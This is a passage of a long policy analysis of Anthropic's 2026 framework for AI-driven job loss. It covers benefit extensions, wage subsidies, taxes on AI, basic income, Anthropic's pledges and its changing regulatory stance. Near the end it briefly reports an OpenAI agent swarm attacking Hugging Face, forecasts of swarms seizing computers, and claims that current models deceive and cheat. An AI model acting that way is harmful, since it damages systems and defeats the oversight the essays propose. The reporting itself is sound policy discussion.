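- 52 at 8.5%

Either the state's rate or the national rate could trigger each level. At 10% unemployment, the state in the example would keep offering up to 52 extra weeks in 2030 and for as long as the rate stayed that high. When the rate fell, people already on extended benefits could keep drawing their remaining weeks for up to six months.

Congress has so far preferred to act case by case, passing temporary expansions of unemployment benefits nine times. In *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber simulated 18 automatic policies from 2001 to 2015 and compared them with what Congress did. For the same total cost, Congress's extensions reached people in weaker labor markets than the automatic ones would have. But emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012,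 and in January 2014 the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none.

The most useful finding for Congress is that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate automatic triggers would add close to nothing to what Congress tends to spend anyway. The triggers look expensive because budget officials compare them with current law, which doesn't include the temporary extensions. An automatic rule would mainly remove the risk that a divided Congress fails to act, which seems worth doing before a crisis.

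### Whether longer benefits discourage work

The usual objection to longer benefits is that people search less hard for a job while receiving them. Mowshowitz is cautious about large extensions for this reason and worries that they can lead people into long-term unemployment.

States extend benefits when unemployment is high, so a simple comparison would wrongly make the benefits look like the cause of the unemployment. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis avoided this problem in a 2019 study of the Great Recession by using errors in the official statistics. The first estimate of a state's unemployment rate is often wrong, and the government corrects it later. Two states with equally weak labor markets could get different extensions because the first estimate for one of them was wrong.

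The extra weeks made almost no difference to unemployment. The results rule out an effect of more than 0.04 percentage points, up or down, for each additional month of benefits. For the 17 months of extensions available at the peak, that comes to at most about 0.7 points, in a period when unemployment reached 10%. Marcus Hagedorn and colleagues had compared neighboring counties across state borders and found that extensions raised unemployment, but two later studies questioned their method and found much smaller effects.

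The framework also relies on a 2021 study by Peter Ganong and colleagues of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, when Congress added $600 a week and later $300. With the larger supplement, someone who had earned $600 a week and would normally have received $300 in benefits got $900. Bank records showed that people found work only slightly more slowly. This suggests that larger payments do little to discourage work, but the study didn't test the effect of paying benefits for longer.

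Ganong and Pascal Noel's *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019), which also used bank records, provides better support for longer payments. Spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 6% when people went onto benefits and by about 12% when the benefits ran out, even though the end was predictable. Ganong and Noel estimated that extending benefits steadies people's spending about four times as much as raising the weekly amount.

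The reassuring results may not apply when benefits start out short. In *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2023) used five decades of differences in how states ran Extended Benefits. They found that extensions substantially raised unemployment when benefits were short, but had minimal effects when benefits were already long, as in the Great Recession. This is a reason to be more careful with the first extension, at 5.5% unemployment, than with the last, at 8.5%.

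None of this research covers a lasting fall in demand for work, when waiting for an old job to return may only waste time. When jobs are scarce, a person who searches less mostly leaves an opening for someone else, and that should hold whether the scarcity is temporary or permanent. The studies therefore give good reason to think longer benefits won't greatly increase unemployment when it is already at 10%, but they can't show whether benefits would delay a change of occupation that people will eventually have to make. Equitable Growth, which wants more generous benefits, also warns that the system was built for cyclical shocks, not for a restructuring of the labor market.

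Congress could reduce this risk by letting people train full-time while drawing extended benefits and by offering career advice before regular benefits end. The framework does not propose either measure as a condition of the longer payments, though it calls for a safety net that helps people move into new vocations.

### Help for the hardest-hit sectors

Workers in industries where AI is destroying jobs quickly could get extra income support, subsidized retraining, and money for job searches and relocation. Anthropic cites evidence that intensive career counseling and help with job searches modestly raise earnings.

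It doesn't specify how officials would choose the industries, which is harder to do for AI than it was for foreign competition. A steel mill's workers all belong to one industry, but insurers, hospitals and retailers all employ accountants. If Congress listed insurance as a hard-hit sector, an insurer's accountant would qualify and a hospital's would not, even if the same software had replaced both. Listing occupations would be fairer. Brookings adds that the help for workers displaced by trade was not effective or flexible enough, and calls for a much stronger version for workers displaced by AI.

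Mowshowitz points out that such aid can backfire if people expect it. If Congress promised two years of support to any translator laid off after 2028, students would have more reason to train as translators in 2027. He thinks the aid works best as a one-time decision. Congress could limit it to people already in the occupation on a date before the announcement, though it would then have to refuse later entrants who were just as unlucky.

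### Basic-needs payments

Anthropic also proposes monthly payments for displaced workers who have used up their unemployment benefits, and for new entrants who can't find a job after a documented search. This is the only income support in the first two tiers designed for the graduates who seem to be suffering most so far. Wyden's bill has a similar allowance of $250 a week for new entrants and the self-employed. Anthropic doesn't specify an amount, a required length of search or an end date.

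The hardest part is deciding what happens when a recipient finds work. If a $1,200 payment stops with the first paycheck, someone who takes a part-time job at $1,000 a month ends up $200 poorer. Reducing the payment gradually helps, but other aid shrinks at the same time. Suppose the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, food and housing aid fall by another 30 cents, and payroll tax takes about 8 cents. The person then keeps about $120 of the $1,000, and few people would work a month for that. Mowshowitz calls this a very high effective marginal tax rate.

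Reducing the payment more slowly costs more. If it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the $1,200 payment ends once someone earns $2,400 a month. At 25 cents, people would still get something until they earned $4,800 a month, which is more than many people who never lost a job earn. Congress could instead let people keep the full payment for their first six months in a new job and reduce it gradually afterwards.

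The framework also offers higher payments to people who take jobs in fields short of workers, such as healthcare, child care and public safety. Since these people would be employed, the payments would amount to a wage subsidy. They would make the jobs more attractive but could also let employers hold down wages that the shortage would otherwise raise.

### The case for slowing displacement

The most unusual idea in Tier 2, which takes up one paragraph, is that Anthropic would support regulations and incentives for firms that "manage the pace of displacement" if disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt. The companion summary mentions only incentives, and so does Amodei's essay, as Fortune describes it. Tier 1's tax credits for keeping workers are an incentive of this kind, but a regulation could force a firm to displace workers more slowly.

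The economic argument is that a firm deciding whether to automate ignores some of the cost to other people. Suppose a claims processor costs an insurer $50,000 a year and AI can do the same work for $20,000. The insurer saves $30,000 whatever happens to her. If she moves straight into another job where her work is worth $50,000, society gains $30,000 too. But if she is unemployed for a year, the insurer processes the same claims as before, she produces nothing, and society has used $20,000 worth of computing to replace someone who had nothing else to do. Over the first year, society comes out ahead only if she finds a comparable job within about seven months. (This ignores the value of her free time and any new customers that cheaper insurance attracts.)

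Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi develop a fuller version of this argument in *Inefficient Automation* (2025). In their model, displaced workers need time to move to new work and can't borrow enough to live on meanwhile. Firms don't take this into account, so they automate too quickly, and the government should slow them down even if it isn't trying to reduce income inequality. In *Optimal Gradualism* (2023), Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo similarly find that temporary taxes on a new technology can improve welfare by spreading the disruption over a longer period.

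Anthropic's other source, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz's *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), argues that where redistribution is costly or incomplete, society should favor technologies that make workers more valuable over those that replace them. It fits less closely because it is mainly about which technologies to develop, not how fast firms adopt them.

In the first two models, delay helps because workers can eventually move to other jobs. If no such jobs appear, giving the claims processor money directly would be better than keeping her in a job that AI can do for less.

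### What a rule might look like

Anthropic insists that any rule must apply to every firm, because a firm that slows its automation alone loses customers to the others. Suppose two insurers, Elm and Fir, each spend $50 million a year on 1,000 claims processors. Fir replaces its processors with AI for $20 million and cuts its premiums. Elm keeps its staff, loses its customers and has to lay off the processors anyway.

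A law could allow each firm to replace no more than, say, 10% of its staff with AI each year. Fir would then have to go as slowly as Elm. But a start-up insurer would have no processors to displace, so it could use AI from its first day and undercut both. Foreign companies selling services to Americans could do the same. The rule would also do nothing for young people looking for a first job, and firms that expected trouble laying people off might hire fewer of them.

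A tax on AI use would apply to the start-up and would discourage firms from using AI in place of new hires as well as existing staff. But it would also apply to a clinic that uses AI so that the same nurses can see more patients. Officials would have to distinguish uses that replace people from uses that help them, even though the same software often does both.

States are already trying narrower measures. Brookings describes Illinois laws that forbid using AI in place of community college faculty and mental health professionals, bills that would make employers assess the effects of automation before introducing it, and New York bills that would tax or deny subsidies to companies that replace workers. Some of these measures are mainly meant to protect the public. A mental health patient may want a human for reasons unrelated to employment, so such laws are a weak precedent for protecting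 claims processors' jobs.

The cost of slowing displacement depends on what would otherwise have happened to the workers. Using the claims processor figures, delaying a million replacements by a year would give up $30 billion if all the workers could have moved straight into equally productive jobs, but save $20 billion if they would all have spent the year unemployed. AI will probably get cheaper, so the loss from each year of delay would grow. A permanent rule would also protect jobs long after the workers could have found better ones.

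Slowing displacement does the most good near the start of a rapid change, but Anthropic would consider these rules at around 10% unemployment, when millions have already lost their jobs. Acting much earlier would mean giving up growth to prevent a crisis that might never come. Congress could design a temporary measure now, test it in one or two occupations, and decide in advance what evidence would start it and when it would expire.

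## Beyond historical peaks: new taxes, shared income and what Anthropic would pay

In Tier 3, unemployment exceeds historical peaks while the economy produces more than ever. Temporary measures are of little use if the jobs never return, so Anthropic also discusses lasting income support and new taxes to fund it. It doesn't endorse any of these options because it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this scenario and wants to fund research first.

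### Why revenue could fall behind

The US government relies heavily on people having jobs, because about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor (Korinek and Lockwood, *The future of tax policy*, 2026). Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of the total and individual income taxes about 49%, and only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income.

Income from capital, such as profits and rising share prices, is taxed at lower rates. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) puts the average tax rate of the richest fifth of households at 25.9%, but estimates that they would pay only about 15% on extra capital income from AI. One reason is that shareholders pay tax on a rise in share prices only when they sell. If they die first, their heirs never pay tax on that rise.

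Fir, the invented insurer, replaced claims processors who earned $50 million a year with AI that costs $20 million. If taxes took 25% of those wages, the government would lose $12.5 million a year. If Fir kept the $30 million it saves as profit and paid 15% tax on it, the government would get $4.5 million back. Even if taxes also took 25% of the $20 million Fir pays the AI company, the government would still collect $3 million less than before, and it might have 1,000 more people to support.

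In a more technical paper, Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labor could ever raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is labor's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut back their work when a tax lowers their take-home pay. Setting ε at 0.5 for illustration gives these results:

| Labor's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
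|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

American taxes of all kinds now raise about 25% of GDP. If labor's share fell to 30%, the government would have to take 87% of wages to raise about that much from labor alone.

Fast growth could solve much of the problem, because a smaller share of a larger economy can still be more money. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) considers a case in which AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, while labor's share falls from 60% to 22.9% within ten years. A transfer of 5.3% of GDP would give workers as a group as much as they would have had without AI. But if growth were 5% and labor's share fell by the same amount, the transfer would have to be about 22% of GDP. Even if workers as a group lost nothing, millions of them could have no income.

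The technology think tank ITIF is even less worried. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calculates that labor's share would have to fall from 57% to about 21% within ten years for tax revenue to end up below its starting level. Matching the starting level is a low standard because ITIF's growth rate appears to include inflation, so the same number of dollars would buy much less after ten years. But ITIF also leaves out the extra tax from growing capital income, which makes its estimate too pessimistic.

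Dynan and colleagues modeled a future in which the number of workers falls by 6% and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Faster growth would still leave federal debt after 30 years below current projections by 49% of GDP. If the extra income went to both capital and labor in the richest fifth of households, debt would be below projections by 94% of GDP. Much of this reduction depends on government spending growing more slowly than the economy, which Dynan and colleagues doubt politicians would allow.

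Anthropic is therefore probably right that revenue would shrink as a share of the economy, but the government could still have more money than before. The worst case is that AI replaces a great many workers without producing exceptional growth.

### From past wages to a common floor

Anthropic would begin by extending the support from the earlier tiers. Unemployment benefits would automatically last longer as the labor market got worse, wage insurance would have higher limits, and basic-needs payments would also go to people who have some work but not enough. As the extensions lengthened, benefits would gradually stop depending on past earnings and move toward a common floor.

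For example, a designer who earned $1,600 a week and a cashier who earned $600 might start with half their old pay, or $800 and $300. A $400 floor would raise the cashier's benefit by $100. The designer's might fall by $100 every three months, reaching $400 after a year. Supporting both would then cost $800 a week instead of $1,100.

Anthropic argues that when people have been out of work for years, tying payments to their past wages becomes harder to justify on grounds of fairness and cost. That seems right, since the designer's old salary may no longer reflect what anyone would pay for her skills. A common floor would also be easy to turn into a basic income later.

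However, the change could weaken public support for the system. Dynan and colleagues point out that Social Security and Medicare have unusual political protection because people feel they have earned their benefits, and a payment unrelated to past work might lack that protection. The speed of the change also matters, because the designer may have a mortgage she took on at her old salary. Anthropic doesn't propose how fast the change should happen or how large the floor should be.

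Anthropic accepts government borrowing to pay for support during a sudden slump, but thinks support for lasting job loss needs a permanent source of revenue. If mass unemployment coincided with inflation or a fiscal crisis, it would favor measures that need no new spending, such as requiring private insurance. Those measures seem unlikely to replace the incomes of tens of millions of people.

### Where new revenue could come from

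The first candidate, a higher capital gains tax, would reach the people who profit most if AI makes a few companies extremely valuable, and the government already knows how to collect it. But a founder whose shares rise by $10 billion owes nothing until she sells, and a higher rate gives her more reason to wait. Congress would also have to end the rule that lets heirs escape the tax. Higher taxes on capital discourage saving and investment, and investors can move their money abroad. ITIF worries that such taxes would slow American companies' investment in AI while China invests heavily.

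Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a broad consumption tax as labor's share falls. Such a tax takes the same share of spending whether people spend now or later, so it doesn't penalize saving. It also reaches people who live on wealth instead of wages. They estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all existing American taxes, so a $100 purchase would cost $137.50. The tax's main defect is that it would fall more heavily on poorer people, who spend more of their income, unless the government returned enough of the money to them.

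A consumption tax would also raise little from owners who reinvest nearly all their profits. Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case, in which AI systems control most capital and use it for purposes that give people nothing to consume. The government would then have to tax that capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4% a year. It depends on how patient people are, because a lower tax today leaves more capital to tax in the future.

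Levies on AI use could be based on computing power, revenue or tokens. They would target the technology that is displacing workers, but their effects depend on who pays. Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing AI services that consumers buy and exempting those that businesses buy. Without that exemption, a hospital would pay the levy on its own AI and again, through higher prices, on the AI its suppliers use. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing computing equipment for now, comparing it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

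The business exemption makes economic sense, but it means Fir would pay nothing on the AI that replaced its claims processors. A levy therefore couldn't easily cover the uses that displace workers and also exempt business investment. Companies could also avoid a levy on AI developers' revenue by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

The last candidate is a tax on the whole digital sector that would fund a "digital dividend". Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, proposes starting with a small cash payment to everyone and increasing it if jobs become scarce across the economy. Starting small would give government a working payment system before it needed to send large sums. It would be difficult, however, to decide which companies are digital. An online shop, or a bank that makes most of its money through software, could argue that it belongs to another sector.

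Anthropic's list omits a tax on unusually high profits, which would be one of the better ways to tax AI companies. Economists call profits beyond what a company needs to justify an investment "rents". In principle, government can tax rents heavily without discouraging the investment. Korinek and Lockwood expect AI to produce large rents if a few companies dominate the market. But it is hard in practice to distinguish rents from the reward for a very risky investment that succeeded.

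Two of these economists have ties to Anthropic. Korinek has an unpaid seat on its Economic Advisory Council and says the company had no input into his analysis with Lockwood. Marinescu is on the company's Economic Advisory Board, according to Empiricrafting, an economics newsletter.

### Ways to share the money

A universal basic income would pay everyone the same amount whether or not they worked, so people wouldn't have to prove they were looking for a job and wouldn't lose the payment if they found one. But most of the money would go to people who don't urgently need it. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest. Replacing existing benefits with a basic income would save money, but it would shift support away from disabled people, the elderly and families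 with children.

A second option is a sovereign wealth fund, in which the government owns shares in companies and uses the returns for the public. If AI companies became enormously profitable, the fund would grow with them. Like the capital accounts, it would be harder for a future Congress to undo than a tax. The idea had some political support when Anthropic published its framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently discussed a similar fund with Senator Bernie Sanders, and on the day of Anthropic's announcement President Trump said he would meet AI executives about "giving back" to the public, according to WBOC, a local broadcaster.

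The government would first have to acquire the shares, and borrowing to buy them would put public money at risk. The government would also become an owner of companies it is supposed to regulate. Under the Advanced AI Framework, the Agency might have to block a model whose withdrawal would cost the public fund billions of dollars.

Giving workers shares in AI companies would let them benefit from the technology that threatens their wages, but Anthropic doesn't specify which workers would get the shares. If only the companies' own employees did, the shares would go to a small and already well-paid group. Giving shares to workers in general might still leave out people who had lost their jobs or had never found one.

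The other possibility is a much larger version of the capital accounts that Anthropic proposes for Tier 1. People would own the money and could decide how to use it. But at a return of 4% a year after inflation, an account would need $300,000 to pay $1,000 a month without shrinking. Accounts that size for all American adults, about 265 million, would require about $80 trillion, or roughly two and a half years of American GDP. A wealth fund that paid the same income would need just as much.

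### Paid work in care and education

Anthropic would also spend part of any gains from AI on jobs that serve people and communities. Schools and health services already lack staff, and AI may be slower to replace people there. These jobs would also keep paid work available for those who want it. Anthropic acknowledges that this last reason rests on a value judgment, that work gives people something money can't, but the staff shortages are reason enough on their own.

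Many Americans seem to share that judgment. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 people, of whom 67% thought it would be mostly bad if robots could do almost any job better and cheaper than humans. When asked how people should get an income in such a world, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a basic income. In an experiment in a refugee camp, employment improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did, and two thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay. A refugee camp is a very unusual setting, so the result may not apply to laid-off American office workers.

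Public employment on this scale has a precedent. In the 1930s, two federal programs each employed about three million people, out of a labor force of about 50 million. A program that employed the same share of the labor force today would have about 10 million workers. At $40,000 each, their wages would cost about $400 billion a year.

Dynan and colleagues think care is better suited to this than construction, which requires more skill and equipment than it did in the 1930s. Some kinds of care take little training, and many older people will need help they can't afford. But not everyone who loses an office job would be good at caring for frail people, and the government would have to turn some applicants away to protect those receiving care.

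### What taxing AI companies could pay for

A basic income of $1,000 a month for 265 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of American GDP. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. A 10% levy on that revenue would raise $6.8 billion, or about $26 a year for each adult. Distributing all of it would give each adult $257.

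| Revenue subject to the levy | Raised at 10% | Per adult per year |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (Anthropic now) | $6.8 billion | $26 |
| $816 billion (12 times as much) | $82 billion | $308 |
| $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $3,774 |
| $31.8 trillion | $3.18 trillion | $12,000 |

The second row is conceivable, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But in that case the levy would pay for little more than a week of the basic income each year. To pay for all of it, AI companies would have to earn about as much as the American economy produces now.

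Taxing AI companies alone would also miss many of the people who profit from AI. A 10% levy on what Fir pays for its AI would raise $2 million, while Fir saves $30 million. That saving goes to Fir's shareholders, or to its customers if competition forces it to cut premiums. If AI companies could charge enough to capture most of these savings, taxing them would raise far more, and a tax on their excess profits would become especially attractive. Until then, a basic income would need a much broader tax.

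A consumption tax of about 15% could cover the $3.2 trillion, if people didn't evade it or cut their spending. An adult who spent $30,000 a year would pay $4,500 and receive $12,000, while one who spent $200,000 would pay $30,000 and receive the same $12,000. Someone who spent $80,000 would break even. The net burden on taxpayers would be much smaller than $3.2 trillion, since many people would mostly be paying for their own basic income. Congress would still have to pass one of the largest tax increases in American history.

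Paying only people who need the money would cost far less. If unemployment reached 25%, as it did in 1933, giving each unemployed person $12,000 a year would cost about $510 billion, a sixth as much. The real cost would be higher because many others would have given up looking for work. Officials would also have to decide who qualified. A levy on AI companies could contribute usefully to targeted support even now. The $6.8 billion from Anthropic would pay about 550,000 people the average unemployment benefit for 26 weeks.

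### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic announced two payments totaling $350 million alongside the framework. The larger, $200 million, is for the Economic Futures Research Fund. On July 22, 2026, Anthropic published *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (Anthropic, 2026), which invites proposals but names no recipients. Anthropic plans to fund mainly projects costing $5 million to $30 million, and none below $1 million. The $200 million would pay for roughly 7 to 40 projects in the $5 million to $30 million range. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals can't.

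The agenda has five priorities:

- how firms introduce AI and what that does to their workers
- retraining, job placement and new routes into careers
- income support for longer and more widespread job loss
- ways for workers to own part of AI-driven growth
- public investment, including guaranteed jobs

Some of the ideas would fill gaps in the evidence. One is a statewide "fire drill" to test the rapid expansion of training that Roodman and Massenkoff also suggest. Another is to pay people a livable income for a long time and study their family life, wellbeing and use of time as well as their work. Anthropic also wants researchers to publish results at key stages, because a final report might come too late to help.

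But these experiments are expensive. Paying someone $12,000 a year for five years costs $60,000, so a $30 million grant could support at most 500 people, with nothing left for the researchers. Such a trial could show how a secure income changes people's lives, but not what would happen to wages, rents and taxes if everyone received one. A private fund also can't impose a tax to test it, so it would have to study taxes that governments already levy.

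The other $150 million is for a national fellowship program to help early-career people bring the benefits of AI to communities across America. In June, Anthropic didn't say how many fellows there would be, how much they would be paid or when the program would start. If each fellow cost $75,000 a year, the money would pay for 2,000 one-year fellowships. These would be valuable for the fellows and perhaps for the communities they serve, but 2,000 is tiny compared with the 1.6 million more people who would be out of work if unemployment rose from its November 2026 level to 5%.

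The $200 million is a lot of money for economic research, but the full $350 million is about two days of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the company did not say how many years it would take to spend it. The money is also a gift to causes Anthropic chose, whereas elected officials would decide how to use the revenue from a tax.

Fortune published an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026) under the headline *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, which the report doesn't support. Anthropic listed levies on AI use among several possible sources of revenue. Amodei wrote in his essay that a basic income "could be financed through taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Neither Anthropic nor Amodei proposed a particular tax, rate or date.

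Anthropic wrote that it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share", and that it would help fund the policies it recommends, including some that private firms don't usually pay for. But it recommends no policy for Tier 3 and hasn't defined its fair share, so nobody can hold it to that promise. It could make a firmer promise without waiting for Congress. Korinek and Lockwood describe windfall clauses, in which AI companies commit in advance to share any exceptionally large gains. Anthropic could, for example, promise the public 10% of any annual revenue above $500 billion. That would cost it nothing at its current size, and $50 billion a year if its revenue reached $1 trillion.

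## How Anthropic's position changed, and the charge of self-interest

In July 2024, Anthropic asked California's legislature to remove several powers over AI developers from a bill. Less than two years later, it recommended similar powers to Congress. Amodei attributes the change to new evidence of danger. Critics point to the company's commercial interests. Anthropic published the framework while preparing to sell shares, and it already did much of what the framework would require of others.

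### From SB 1047 to the June framework

SB 1047 was a California bill about catastrophic risks from models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. In its final form, it would have made developers write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers changed it. It argued that safety research was too young for the state to prescribe methods, so companies should choose their own and answer in court if they caused a catastrophe. It also wanted to remove a planned state agency for frontier models. Under its proposal, the state could have acted before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to write, publish or carry out a safety plan, if it lied about the plan, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

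Lawmakers accepted many of these requests. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

On October 31, 2024, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act within 18 months. The paper called for companies to publish their safety policies and for governments to have some way of checking that companies followed them. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a federal transparency standard, and that September it endorsed SB 53, a disclosure bill that California later passed.

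| Anthropic's position | What government could have done to a developer |
|---|---|
| July 2024 letter | Sue after a catastrophe, or act earlier in the three cases above |
| August 2024 letter | Sue over a violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat, and ask a court to stop it |
| October 2024 post | Make it publish a safety policy and check that it complied |
| July 2025 proposal | Penalize it for not publishing, or for lying |
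| Support for SB 53, September 2025 | Fine it up to $1 million per violation |
| June 2026 framework | Fine it in proportion to revenue, forbid further deployments, or restrict a model already on sale |
| November 2026 essay | Also block the training of a model, or make it wait before using one to build the next |

The June framework therefore differed sharply from Anthropic's position in 2025, but less from its position in 2024, when the company had already accepted that a court might stop an imminent catastrophe. The framework added an agency with the power to act on a significant risk that was not yet imminent.

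### Whether new evidence explains the change

Amodei gives two reasons for having waited. One is early uncertainty about the risks. The other is that few policymakers were willing to do more, so transparency and similar measures felt like "all that was possible".

The second reason fits Washington better than California. California's legislature passed SB 1047 about a week after Amodei's letter to Newsom, so legislators there were willing to go further. Anthropic had helped weaken the bill and then gave it lukewarm support. Amodei now says he had "mixed feelings" about it.

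Uncertainty about the risks is a better explanation, at least for hacking. In 2024 nobody had seen a model with Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. But Anthropic already knew the broad categories of danger. Its first voluntary safety policy, in September 2023, covered biological weapons and models acting autonomously. It lacked good tests and proven safeguards, and it still lacks some of them, particularly for loss of control.

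Amodei's worry about rigid rules also applied only partly to SB 1047, because the bill let each developer write its own safety plan. A company that found its biology tests were useless could have replaced them without a new law.

The timing supports Amodei's account. The 18 months Anthropic gave governments to act in October 2024 ran out at the end of April 2026, about three weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had predicted roughly when stronger rules would become urgent, and then asked for them. The change was also more gradual than the essay suggests. Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported in early 2026, as transparency legislation, but the law also requires outside audits.

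The explanation is mostly credible, but it is not a good defense of the policy. Waiting for clear evidence of a harm is dangerous if the harm is irreversible. In 2024, California could have passed a law with a blocking power that took effect only once tests showed a specified dangerous ability. Anthropic's own safety policy already worked much like this, with stricter safeguards for more capable models.

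### From a list of ideas to three tiers

Anthropic took the conditional approach to jobs. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected nine ideas, mostly from outside economists and policy experts, and sorted them into three scenarios by how badly AI disrupted the labor market. Anthropic stressed that these were not necessarily its own positions. Most of the main ideas reappeared in June 2026, though not always in the same place.

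| Idea in October 2025 | In the June 2026 framework |
|---|---|
| Grants to employers who train new workers on the job | Tier 1, as grants for training in particular industries |
| Tax breaks for retraining and keeping workers | Tier 1, as credits for moving workers into new roles |
| Help for displaced workers, modeled on aid for people who lost jobs to trade | Tier 2, for the hardest-hit sectors |
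| Taxes on tokens or computing power | Tier 3, without endorsement |
| A sovereign wealth fund with stakes in AI | Tier 3, without endorsement |
| Faster permits for data centers and power lines | No counterpart in the tiers |
| Closing corporate tax loopholes | No counterpart in the tiers |

Some of the details changed too. The idea for the training grant came from American Compass, a conservative think tank, which suggested $10,000 a year per trainee, funded from existing subsidies for higher education. The aid for displaced workers would have started at about $700 million a year. The June framework gives no comparable figures for either. It adds wage insurance, longer unemployment benefits, basic-needs payments and rules to slow displacement, and it recommends the measures in the first two tiers instead of only listing them.

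Between the two documents, Amodei (2026) published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's dangers. In it, he repeated his warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He argued that workers might not adapt as they had to earlier technologies, because AI is advancing so fast and can do such a wide range of mental work. He favored progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular, and wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Kahn (2026), in the title of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

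New evidence explains Anthropic's shift on economic policy less well than its shift on safety. By March 2026, Anthropic's researchers had found no clear rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI. Amodei argues that lasting job loss is a "decent possibility" and that preparing for it takes time. That is a sensible reason to plan early, and the plan would cost little if he is wrong, because the larger measures would begin only if unemployment rose.

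One change worked in Anthropic's favor. In October 2025 it placed taxes on tokens and computing power in the middle scenario, and said they deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue and profits. In June 2026 it moved them to Tier 3, when unemployment would already have passed its historical peaks. At 10% unemployment, AI companies would face no new tax. But Tier 2's rules to slow displacement could directly reduce Anthropic's sales. The company also raised its financial commitment from the $10 million it announced in 2025 to $350 million.

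### The autumn essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026) called for AI models to improve more slowly. He had not called for this in June, when Anthropic published the framework.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR's findings in November supported this. The second was the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The attack was real, but the second reason depends on this forecast.

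Amodei thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, similar to what some bank supervisors have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because some of this coordination could be legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

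On November 30, Amodei outlined what a law might contain. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, describes the five principles, which would close several gaps in the June text.

| Gap in the June framework | November proposal |
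|---|---|
| A powerful internal model might wait six months for its first risk report | An assessment whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use |
| The blocking power might cover only released models | Power to block releases and internal training |
| Evaluators mainly review finished reports | Evaluators working inside the company |
| Nothing limits the use of AI to build better AI | A waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next |
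| No link between a model's abilities and how well its developer can control it | Ability thresholds that a model may not cross without matching gains in safety and security |

The waiting period is the most original of these. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, finishes its internal model Osprey on March 1. Under a 90-day rule, Alder could not use Osprey to develop its successor until May 30. It could presumably keep using its older models for that work, and it would have three months to find out whether Osprey behaves as intended.

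If the rule applied only to a "significantly more capable" model, Alder could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. To prevent this, Congress would need to measure each model against the last one that had completed a wait. It would also have to separate safety work from research that makes models more capable, though a better tool for finding bugs in training code helps with both. According to Parekh, Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure of ability based on perplexity, which normally means how well a model predicts text. This would give officials a number, but not one that directly shows whether a model is dangerous.

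Amodei also took a stronger position on state law. The June clause would have let a demanding federal law displace state rules on the same subjects. In November he wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei's essay is an early outline, and it also leaves open how much evidence a government would need to block a model.

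### The charge of self-interest

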